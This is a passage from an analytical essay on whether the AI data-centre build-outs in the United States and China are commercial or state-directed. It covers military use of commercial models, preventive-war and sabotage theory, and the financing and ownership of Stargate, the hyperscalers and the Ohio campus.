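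But 梅 explains the companies' enthusiasm largely in commercial terms. They want bigger markets, lighter regulation and more predictable support, and they are more likely to get these if their technology is of national importance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer say something similar about American lobbying, but 梅 thinks the resulting partnership is real.

Each side also finds it easier to see strategy in the other. Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that both countries are building "AI empires". The editors' introduction to the Chinese translation, IPP评论's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是"帝国技术"* (2026), warned readers that applying the word "empire" to China reflected Western ideological bias, but raised no such objection for the United States.

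### American models at war

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI show that the American military wants the best commercial models and will pay for them. The four awards could total $800 million, more than all the priced Chinese contracts in the CSET dataset combined. However, $800 million is the most the Pentagon may spend, and the Chinese figure omits secret purchases. 虎嗅网's *美国科技巨头深度侵蚀公共权力的表现与影响* (2026), a Chinese essay on the power of American technology companies, reports that Palantir, a data-analysis firm, won more than $2 billion in national-security contracts in 2023 and 2024.

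The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed that such purchases can bring commercial AI into combat. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model that Anthropic also sells to businesses and the public. After that, no Chinese planner could reasonably assume that American commercial AI would be kept out of a war.

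Wartime use is still poor evidence of why anyone built the model or the data centres behind it, since armies have long used civilian lorries, ships and telephones. Maven's history also counts against central direction. Google declined to renew its contract on the project in 2018 after employees protested, and although it has since returned to military work, it was able to leave. The Iran war is strong evidence that the American state will use commercial AI for its own ends, and the DeepSeek contracts are weaker evidence of the same for China.

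### Whether support amounts to direction

Most of the evidence in both cases shows governments praising their AI companies, buying from them and relaxing rules for them. A government can do all of this without having planned or directed any investment. Praise takes little effort, and politicians like to be associated with large investments. Public purchases are tiny compared with private spending in the United States. Deregulation lets companies do what they already wanted to do. Abiri records that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", but a politician could say the same about an industry with no strategic value.

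Governments also have economic reasons to want data-centre construction to continue. In an article that IPP评论 translated in August 2026, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison describes a growing "national security-AI industrial complex", in which the American government is becoming an important customer of the leading AI companies. But he also lists the government's hope that AI will raise productivity enough to ease its deficits and debt, and notes that AI investment accounts for most of America's recent growth. For these economic reasons, a president would want to avoid a collapse in construction even without considering China.

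Supporters of the state-race view reply that direct orders are the wrong kind of evidence to look for. In modern industrial policy, governments rarely order a company to build something. They change the costs and risks of building through permits, purchases, standards, trade rules and sometimes [equity stakes or guarantees], and leave companies to respond.

Suppose a company is considering ten sites and will build wherever it expects a return of at least 10 percent. Six sites qualify. The government then speeds up permits, so every site would start earning a year sooner, and two more qualify. The company chose and paid for all eight sites, but the faster permits gave the country a third more capacity. An analyst who looked only for government orders would miss this effect.

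The history of technology supports the reply. 梅 points out that American leadership in semiconductors, aerospace and the internet grew out of state strategy, defence demand, university research and private industry. In the early 1960s the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced, and without those orders the industry would have grown more slowly. But the government is plainly not the main customer for AI compute, so its influence today has to come mostly through rules and permits, where it is harder to measure.

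The reply shows that a state can shape investment without commanding it, but not how much of the present building depends on the state. In the example, six of the eight sites would exist even under a government with no ambitions, so a rival that counted all eight as a strategic programme would overestimate the threat. The argument may also be too broad. If praise, purchases and light regulation are enough to make an industry an instrument of the state, then almost every successful industry is one, and the argument no longer helps distinguish commercial investment from a drive for dominance.

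Companies can also influence the state. The essay in 虎嗅网 argues that American technology companies have captured much of the government's rule-making on AI, helped by more than $100 million in lobbying in 2024 and 2025. In this account, the companies supply the technology for American digital hegemony and the government protects their interests abroad, so the companies could just as accurately be described as using the state to compete.

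Cases where companies and governments want different things provide better evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Superville and Tang report that Trump made his remark about keeping the lead over China the next day, when asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. The president was more committed to the race than some of the executives taking part in it, which counts against the view that companies invented the race to get favours. But Trump did not order anyone to keep building, so the episode is good evidence of what the American government wants and much weaker evidence that it controls the pace.

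China's drive for self-reliance could provide a similar test. A company that cared only about profit would buy the best chips for the price, wherever they came from. If Beijing made Chinese companies use slower domestic chips at their own expense while better foreign ones were legally on sale, that would be stronger evidence of a state drive than anything in the speeches or the five-year plan.

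## The view that motive matters less than what a state could take over

Even if a foreign defence ministry knew for certain that a company was building for profit, it might not be very reassured. People who hold this view can accept that Amazon and Alibaba build data centres for their cloud customers. They argue that a rival still has to plan for what a government could do with the data centres if it took them over, whoever paid for them.

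Military planners have long prepared for a neighbour's forces rather than its current intentions, because intentions can change in a week while a tank division takes years to raise. Applying the same reasoning to commercial property is much more controversial.

### Why private ownership gives limited comfort

Patell and Guest address the question as an objection to their own paper, which is about how the US government could reassure its rivals. In America, companies have the strongest motive and ability to develop powerful AI, so a critic might ask why the government should have to reassure anyone. They reply with three reasons, all of which also apply to China.

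A government can buy the capability while the company stays independent. Private contractors already make many American weapons, and Lockheed Martin's private ownership doesn't make its fighters less worrying to Chinese generals. A company can refuse to sell, as Google did when it withdrew from Maven in 2018, but Maven continued with other suppliers. When several companies have similar models, a government needs only one of them to agree.

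Governments and companies may also grow closer, though this is a prediction and the evidence for it is weaker. A data centre begun in 2026 could still be running under a president and a chief executive nobody can predict today. Ownership figures describe only the present, and DeepSeek's talks with a state-backed fund show how quickly a company can move closer to the state. Companies could also move further from the state, so a rival that assumes they will only move closer is being pessimistic.

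Finally, rivals may believe in state ties that do not exist, as some Chinese military researchers did when they treated a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. 李 and 杨 made a similar mistake about Stargate, and American officials could do the same with a Chinese company in which the state owns nothing. Such beliefs can make the response to a data centre dangerous even though the data centre itself is no more dangerous, and a government cannot prevent this just by keeping its distance from the industry.

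### Why a peaceful owner cannot promise enough

The third view rests on a more general difficulty called the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot easily promise today not to use power it will hold tomorrow. The political scientist James Fearon set it out in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail, and one of his answers was that the stronger side may be unable to bind itself to the settlement. Robert Powell developed this idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), showing that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims.

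For example, suppose that states A and B each hold half of something worth 100 points. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 10 points by fighting. At even odds, each state can expect 40 points from a war, an average of 50 minus the 10 lost, so both prefer peace.

B then learns that data centres under construction in A will reduce B's chance of winning a war to one in ten. A later war would be worth nothing to B (10 points minus the 10 lost in the fighting) and 80 points to A. A would then reject any settlement that gave it less than 80, so B could get at most 20. A war now is still worth 40 to B, so B may attack even though neither state wanted a war.

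A would gladly prevent this. If it could permanently guarantee B 45 points, B would get 5 more than by fighting, and A would keep 55, 15 more than it could expect from a war now. But once A is strong, it can get 80 by fighting, so it has a reason to break its promise, and B can foresee this.

It helps B only a little that a peaceful company owns the data centres. The company may be honest about its plans, but it cannot make promises for a future government that controls the land under its buildings.

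Private ownership still matters, and a formula from Patell and Guest helps show how much. They consider a state that is restrained today but may have turned aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. Its rival should hold off from preventive war as long as p ≤ c/V, where p is the chance of the turn to aggression, c is the rival's loss from a preventive war, and V is the rival's loss if the other state used its advantage. In the example, B would lose 10 of its 50 points in a war now and all 50 in the worst later outcome. B should hold off as long as the chance of that outcome is no more than one in five.

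The same formula works if p is the chance that a government takes over a company's data centres and uses them against B. Suppose private ownership lowers that chance from 30 percent to 10 percent. B then has no reason to attack, so private ownership has prevented a conflict. If ownership lowers the chance only from 60 percent to 30 percent, the chance is still above B's threshold for attacking. The owners' and the government's motives both affect p, so the strictest version of the third view, that motive does not matter at all, is wrong by its own reasoning. The more moderate claim, that a commercial motive may not be enough to prevent an attack, still holds.

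In practice p may be quite low, since several conditions must all hold. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would want to use one to destroy other countries. If B put even odds on each of the three, the combined chance would be one in eight, which is below the threshold even without any reassurance. A rival may also expect to catch up later, so that it needs to feel safe for only a few years.

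### Whether states would strike first

The best-known case for expecting preventive action is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). They expect states to threaten or sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The possible methods range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes.

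They do not exempt private projects. They use the phrase "AI Manhattan Projects" for corporate efforts too, although they think a state compound in the desert would be an especially visible target. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) place the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A company or a ministry that crossed that line could provoke sabotage. In their view, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for instance.

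Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. They compare preventive action against AI to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues want attackers to spare data centres that serve consumers, but the same building can also run AI research without looking any different. If attackers did so, a government would have a reason to protect a dangerous project by placing it among ordinary commercial work, which would make all commercial sites more suspect.

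Sabotage would also deter only under narrow conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep its technology from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if companies improved their defences against hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity at a private laboratory could therefore increase the risk of a physical attack.

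Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states at all. A state that halts its programme for fear of sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope to be spared. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still be useful because it would push rivals towards less alarming methods and make them spend money on protection. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than that nobody would build superintelligence.

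Others at RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of nuclear strategy, judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which pressure to act early could lead to war. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this comparison from wars to preventive attacks generally.

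Burdette and Demelash think the leading state is more likely to attack, whereas in the example above the attacker is the state falling behind. If they are right, the country with less compute has more reason to fear for its data centres.

The two camps are mostly discussing different actions, so they disagree less than they appear to. If a preventive war were likely to turn nuclear, B might lose 45 of its 50 points by starting one, and should hold off unless it was at least 90 percent sure of the worst. A deniable cyberattack that would lose B only 1 point would be worth trying above a 2 percent chance. (The formula assumes that the attack succeeds, so both thresholds should be higher.) One can therefore consistently expect a good deal of sabotage and very little war. The danger is that a state would misjudge its rival's response, and an attack that it expected to do it little harm would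 start a far more damaging conflict.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that states have an incentive to sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in Root's model when two states play the game only once, but those states never face later retaliation. Conditions for cooperation can appear when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

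Beliefs about the technology may matter more than its actual capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a large advantage to whoever got it first recommended more aggressive responses, even though these would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is weak evidence of what a president would do, since participants in an exercise risk nothing, but it suggests that the officials most convinced of AI's importance would also be the quickest to act. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) sees a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely.

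Attacks on data centres so far offer little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Private ownership did not protect the buildings, but the war had already begun when Iran bombed them.

A government that fears what a rival could take over has options other than attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy they call "Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand a rival's lead. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, restraint and mutual assurance over threats. One advantage of resilience is that a government can pursue it without knowing why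 its rival is building AI capacity. But the rival may see the government's additional data centres and better AI defences as the capacity it fears.

### How much a government could really take

The case for preventive action depends heavily on a decisive advantage being possible, which Fearon himself doubts. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he considers how AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding all of an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. Other scholars they cite think that spies would soon wipe out any lead.

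If Fearon is right, B's odds would not fall to near one in ten, and most of the reason to act early would disappear. This is the best objection to the alarming version of the third view. Some danger would remain, though, because Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Another objection is that commercial capacity is hard to seize. A state laboratory has one chain of command, so its government can quickly give it a new task. American compute is spread among competing companies with their own software, staff and contracts, and many of their customers are foreign. If Washington took a third of a cloud provider's capacity for a year, the provider would have to break its promises to customers, many of whom would move elsewhere and be slow to come back. Customers would also complain loudly, and a foreign government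 might first hear of the takeover from its own companies, whose services had stopped working.

That warning would be valuable, but a government would not need to seize everything. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so Washington would have to deal with only a few boards, and a single very large site might be enough to train one military model. Washington could also take new capacity before customers moved in, so nobody's service would fail. China has much less compute to redirect, but its national computing network could make redirecting it easier. In both countries, a partial, quiet takeover is more plausible than a complete one and harder to notice.

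The third view may also count too much as hostile. In 1942 American car makers stopped producing civilian cars and turned to tanks, aircraft and engines. A government that treated anything a rival could take over as hostile would have had to see every car factory in Detroit as a threat, along with most shipyards and chemical works. By that standard, every large economy is always preparing for war. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole for a related reason. AI has uses across the whole economy and is not a specific weapon, although there can still be an arms race in its military applications.

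Defenders of the third view can reply that AI can be converted to military use faster: the car makers needed months to replace their machinery, whereas a data centre can switch from advertising to military work in a day. But Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. A government that took over a data centre might have a design for a better missile within days, but it would still need a factory to build it.

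The size of the possible loss is a better reason to treat AI differently from cars. In Patell and Guest's formula, a state has grounds for preventive action only when the chance that a rival government will take over an industry and put it to hostile use, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the loss from acting. For most industries, the loss from hostile use would come nowhere near threatening national survival, so even a high chance of takeover justifies only competition. Compute would be an exception if it could produce a decisive advantage. If it cannot, a rival's data centres are more like its shipyards. A prudent government watches them and may try to match them, but has no good reason to attack them.

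## Who pays, who decides and who bears the loss in the United States

A commercial data centre should run on private money, and its investors should lose that money if customers don't come. A state project should involve public money, or officials who decide where it is built and who may use it. An outsider can partly tell the two apart by asking, for each part of the build-out, who funds it, who loses if it fails, who chooses the site and the power supply, and who gets priority in using the compute.

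### The hyperscalers

The hyperscalers long paid for data centres out of their earnings from advertising, software and cloud services. Amazon's earnings no longer cover its capital expenditure. Chittum reports that its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year. Amazon still expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, and it will have to cover any shortfall by using its savings, borrowing or selling shares.

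Some of the borrowing is easy to see. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Oracle announced in February 2026 that it would raise $45–50 billion that year, about half of it as debt. Other borrowing is less visible, as at Meta's Louisiana site, which is mainly owned by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages. Meta's first lease there lasts only four years, so the outside investors could lose money if it left. Meta promised them a capped payment if it left within the first 16 years and the site had lost too much of its value, so its shareholders would bear part of that loss.

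Shareholders have already suffered some such losses. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, which wiped out $500 billion of market value on the worst trading day in the company's history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell roughly 7 percent that evening. Microsoft's had risen about 4 percent the day before, on strong cloud growth. It is too early to tell from this whether companies will cut their spending plans when investors react badly to them. Amazon confirmed its plan in the same results that drove its shares down, and investors were also worried about slower growth in Google's search business and Amazon's advertising. The companies' plans for 2027 will be better evidence.

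Some of the hyperscalers' risk comes from the possibility that OpenAI can't pay them. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that its commercial backlog had reached $625 billion and that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of it. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for some $280 billion of promised services.

The companies choose most of their own sites, subject to land, permits and the electricity a utility can supply. They also decide who gets the compute. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, so giving capacity to one customer means another has to wait. The government normally waits like other customers, although the Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Because that authority also covers steelworks and tyre factories, it isn't evidence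 of why a data centre was built.

### Stargate

Stargate's partners said in January 2025 that they would spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. They planned up to 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. The federal government was to provide none of the money. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor to OpenAI, quickly wrote that the partners did not have the money. The $500 billion was indeed a target rather than money already raised.

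The money has come site by site. By May 2025 the developer Crusoe and its backers had raised $15 billion for the first campus, at Abilene in Texas. Oracle leases the buildings there, installs the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. That autumn, Bloomberg reported that banks were preparing $38 billion of loans for two more sites, in Texas and Wisconsin. Together these sums are about a tenth of the target, but they do not include everything the partners have raised, and they mostly leave out the chips, which cost more than the buildings.

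In this arrangement, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the developer, and the developer repays the banks. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years, far more than OpenAI earned at the time. If OpenAI fell short on its payments, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings, so private parties would bear the loss, Oracle's shareholders before the banks.

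By late 2025 the partners had announced sites with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, according to BriefGlance's *OpenAI & SoftBank Fuel AI Race with $1B Bet on Energy Infrastructure*. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Datacenter Knowledge, listed campuses in Wisconsin, Ohio and New Mexico by July 2026, as well as projects in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Plans in Britain and Norway had faltered, and disagreements between the partners over control and ownership had caused delays. At Abilene the first buildings opened unusually quickly, but bad weather disrupted the local grid and interrupted operations.

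OpenAI and Oracle also cut back a planned expansion at Abilene because financing was difficult and they had revised their demand forecasts. This is good evidence for the commercial view, since a government determined to have the capacity would be unlikely to scale back its best-known site because lenders had doubts. But the cutback would do little to reassure a rival, because Microsoft has arranged with Crusoe to use additional facilities on the same campus, so an American company will have the compute anyway.

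Stargate has had state money from the beginning, though not from the American state, through MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 with its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as a founding partner. Governments are more openly involved in the project abroad than in the United States. The UAE campus is part of a planned 5 GW site in Abu Dhabi, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as building on a technology framework between the two governments. G42, the UAE's national AI champion, leads the consortium, with American companies as partners.

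By the second half of 2026, Stargate was more a name for a group of separately financed sites than a single programme. OpenAI did not use the name when it announced a lease on a site in southern Ohio that could be the largest of all.

### The Ohio campus

The site is near Piketon in Pike County, around a closed plant that enriched uranium for the US military. Officials broke ground there in March 2026 for a 10 GW data-centre campus with its own power stations, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is to build. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the campus. The total cost, with chips, could exceed $500 billion, according to GovConWire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, which summarises the report. In this kind of guarantee, called a backstop, a third party promises to cover a borrower's debts or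 lease payments if the borrower cannot. OpenAI needed one because it had never made a profit and had no investment-grade credit rating.

The companies signed on 17 August. OpenAI leased about 8 GW for 20 years, the amount SB Energy expects to have left for computers from 10 GW of generation. Nvidia guaranteed at most $105 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the $145 billion reduction arises because the guarantee covers less capacity, although Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, linked the smaller figure to worries about artificial demand for chips. The $105 billion covers only the first 4.25 GW, or about $25 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia has an option on the remaining 3.75 GW. At the same rate, a guarantee for the whole lease would be about $198 billion.

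#### Whose money

SB Energy, whose shareholders are SoftBank and OpenAI, will build, own and operate the data centres. Nvidia is adding $1.5 billion, but most of the rest of the money has yet to be raised. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) cites people close to the deal as saying that the financing structure was not yet defined. It would include shares, possibly sold by listing SB Energy on the stock market, followed by loans and perhaps bonds. This is hard to reconcile with Senator Bernie Moreno's claim in March that the project was "fully funded" because SoftBank had committed the money (WYSU, 2026). Moreno was contrasting the project with Intel's delayed chip factories elsewhere in Ohio, which the federal government subsidises.

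The chips are paid for separately. In July Nvidia was also discussing whether to finance up to $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases, but the companies announced no such agreement when they announced the lease. Nvidia and six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, plan to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure, so that others would share this kind of risk. Nvidia notes that the plan still depends on final agreements.

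The public money goes into the power supply and comes from Japan. In a trade deal that cut American tariffs on its exports to 15 percent, Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States. The pledge includes $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation at the Ohio site. The US government therefore contributed to the plant by lowering tariffs, which costs the Treasury revenue but would not appear in any AI budget.

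So far Japan has lent only a small part of this. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state bank, signed its first loan in April. JBIC (2026) put its own share at about $630 million and the total with private banks at $1.885 billion, less than 6 percent of the pledge. A Japanese state insurer covers the private banks. IFR's *Lenders eye Japan's US investments* reports that JBIC made only $9.4 billion of new commitments of all kinds in the year to March 2025, and also mentions reservations among lenders. Japan may well find the money, but it would have to lend on a scale new to it.

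Accounts differ on whose power plant it is. According to GovConWire, the electricity belongs to the US government, which will pay SB Energy a fee to run the plant. The US and Japanese governments will share the proceeds until Japan has recovered its investment, after which the United States will take 90 percent. The Energy Department's fact sheet, *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), says that SB Energy is building the plant and that technology companies are paying for their own energy. Both accounts could be accurate if SB Energy builds and runs the plant and the data centre pays for the power it uses. But a foreign analyst who read only the fact sheet would mistake a government-owned power supply for a private one.

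#### Who loses

OpenAI starts paying only when completed capacity becomes available. If construction fails or runs late, SB Energy and any lenders to it bear the loss first.

The guarantee applies once the buildings are open. Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value of $80 billion (the numbers are invented), OpenAI goes bankrupt, and the owner can get only $50 billion by finding another tenant or selling. Nvidia would pay the missing $30 billion. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, Nvidia could also take over the lease, and OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out. If OpenAI is bankrupt, Nvidia may not recover much of that money.

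The risk to Nvidia is larger than the example suggests, because its losses would probably come at the same time. OpenAI is most likely to miss its rent if demand for AI disappoints, and Nvidia would then be selling fewer chips and a new tenant would pay less. Nvidia could survive a bad outcome, since the $105 billion cap is only a little more than the $96.2 billion of revenue it reported for a single quarter in 2026. It also has an ordinary business reason to take the risk. It will be the only chip supplier on the site, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the first 4.25 GW could bring it as much as $200 billion in revenue. Critics call such deals circular because the seller helps to pay for its own sales. Huang denies that this deal is circular, but even if it is, the money is moving between private companies.

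The Japanese state bank and insurer would bear much of any loss on the power plant, and the US government would lose income it had hoped for. SB Energy has promised to pay the full $4.2 billion cost of new transmission lines, so local electricity customers should be safe if the companies keep their word.

Pike County shares the risk that the campus stays small. On 18 November 2026 its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet that had been finalized at 1:30 that morning (Salley 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Under the published terms, each building would be free of property tax for 15 years (Pike County 2026). In return, the company would pay schools and local governments the full $1.5 billion only if it builds all 17 data centres. About $120 million would be due whatever happens, and the rest would depend on how many buildings operate. With five buildings,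 the county's schools and governments would receive about $526 million.

#### Who chooses, and who comes first

Federal officials' role at this site is the best American evidence so far that the state is shaping the build-out as well as praising it. The Energy Department is leasing part of the site to a company affiliated with SB Energy. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to determine which company would get the electricity, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each approached him about it. Hyperscalers normally choose a site and then look for power, but by this account companies went to a cabinet member to ask for power he was helping to allocate.

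It is unclear how much difference Lutnick made. OpenAI already owned part of SB Energy and had been SoftBank's partner in Stargate since 2025, so it might have won the lease without help. The interest from three rivals also suggests that the same demand would have produced data centres somewhere else. Bill Fehrman, the head of the utility AEP, said this type of investment "would not be possible" without the administration and the other partners, but he was quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), a press release about a project that will expand his company's network. It seems safer to conclude that the government influenced where the campus went, and perhaps who got it, than that it caused the capacity to exist.

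The administration also could not simply push the project through. In June it made the campus the first data-centre project in a federal programme that coordinates permits for complex projects, but the programme does not waive any environmental law. Ohio's environmental agency found one application incomplete in July. The Army Corps of Engineers then delayed another permit after SB Energy changed its plans to avoid a cultural site, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). SB Energy has since cut the area in its application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500, all of it private land. The first buildings may therefore not be on the federal land featured prominently in official announcements.

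OpenAI has priority in using the compute. OpenAI (2026) says it will use the site to train advanced models and serve its products, and to "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory". Neither its announcement nor the SB Energy (2026) press release mentions any government right to the chips. But the Energy Department said in March that the data centre "could have dedicated support of advanced research", including in national security. The word "could" may be insignificant, or officials may have been hoping for an arrangement with the tenant. If the government does own the electricity, it would have some leverage over the tenant without owning any chips. That leverage would come later, because the first phase will run largely on the existing grid.

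The campus is still mostly a plan. In mid-November SB Energy was starting to grade a limited area and expected to begin building the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of OpenAI's lease, before the end of the year. That phase should open from 2028 and the last in 2032. By August, the permit process had begun for only one gas project of about 2 GW, out of the 9.2 GW of gas generation planned.

Governments are also providing land or arranging finance for projects outside Ohio. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced a data-centre campus at another of its old uranium sites, in Paducah, Kentucky, and described the investment of more than $100 billion as privately funded. In August the Japanese state bank signed loans for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. Including the private banks' share, the first loans for Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas total about $6.5 billion. E&E News' *Details emerge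 about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* says Japan has promised more than $100 billion for three American energy projects, and connects them to the administration's effort to compete with China in building AI infrastructure.

### The backstop that Washington refused

OpenAI's search for a guarantor caused a political argument nine months before Nvidia agreed to become one. On 5 November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a backstop to make it easier to borrow for chips. She withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five leading developers, and if one failed, others would take its place.

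Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. In the same statement he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annual revenue of a little over $20 billion. With commitments so large relative to revenue, lenders would have liked a government guarantee on the debt.

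OpenAI had nonetheless sought public support. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, it asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of equipment that the industry needs. Altman rejected guarantees for data centres but thought guarantees for chip factories might make sense for the country. The distinction is reasonable, but cheaper American chips and transformers would also lower OpenAI's costs.

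Sacks's refusal is evidence for the commercial view, since a government that regarded OpenAI as its instrument would be unlikely to announce in advance that it could fail. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Sacks was relaxed about losing one developer because he expected the others to survive, and the government might act differently if all five were in trouble at once. In 2008 American officials let one investment bank fail and then rescued much of the banking system within weeks. Lenders who expect a similar rescue may already be taking more risk than they otherwise would, even though nobody has promised them one.

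### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has been more willing to take shares in companies than to guarantee their debts. In June 2025 it obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants that Congress had already approved. In May 2026 it took stakes in nine developers of quantum computers, including IBM. These deals are complete, but none of the companies is a leading AI developer, and only Intel's business is closely related to the data-centre boom.

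A government stake in OpenAI was still only under discussion in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, this would be worth $42.6 billion. The plan could extend to other AI developers and might need an act of Congress. Trump had confirmed the discussions in June, saying such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

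Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year before that, so the company had offered the government shares before Altman rejected government guarantees. These positions are compatible because shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts. But a government with $42.6 billion at stake would have a reason to keep the company from failing, and perhaps to regulate it more gently, which OpenAI might value highly. Because the offer came from the company, it also looks more like the lobbying described in the first view than like a state taking control.

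The Chinese state's average stake in the AI champions that Cheng and Lim studied was not much more than 5 percent, and it too sometimes holds golden shares. American officials have long cited such holdings as proof that Chinese companies are not really private. If 5 percent and a veto would turn a Chinese company into an arm of the state, the same terms would do so at OpenAI; otherwise, American officials should worry less about the Chinese shareholdings. A small stake does not settle who is in charge in either country, and the American government has found that it can exert power over a company without one. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, then lifted them at the beginning of July, without owning any part of Anthropic.

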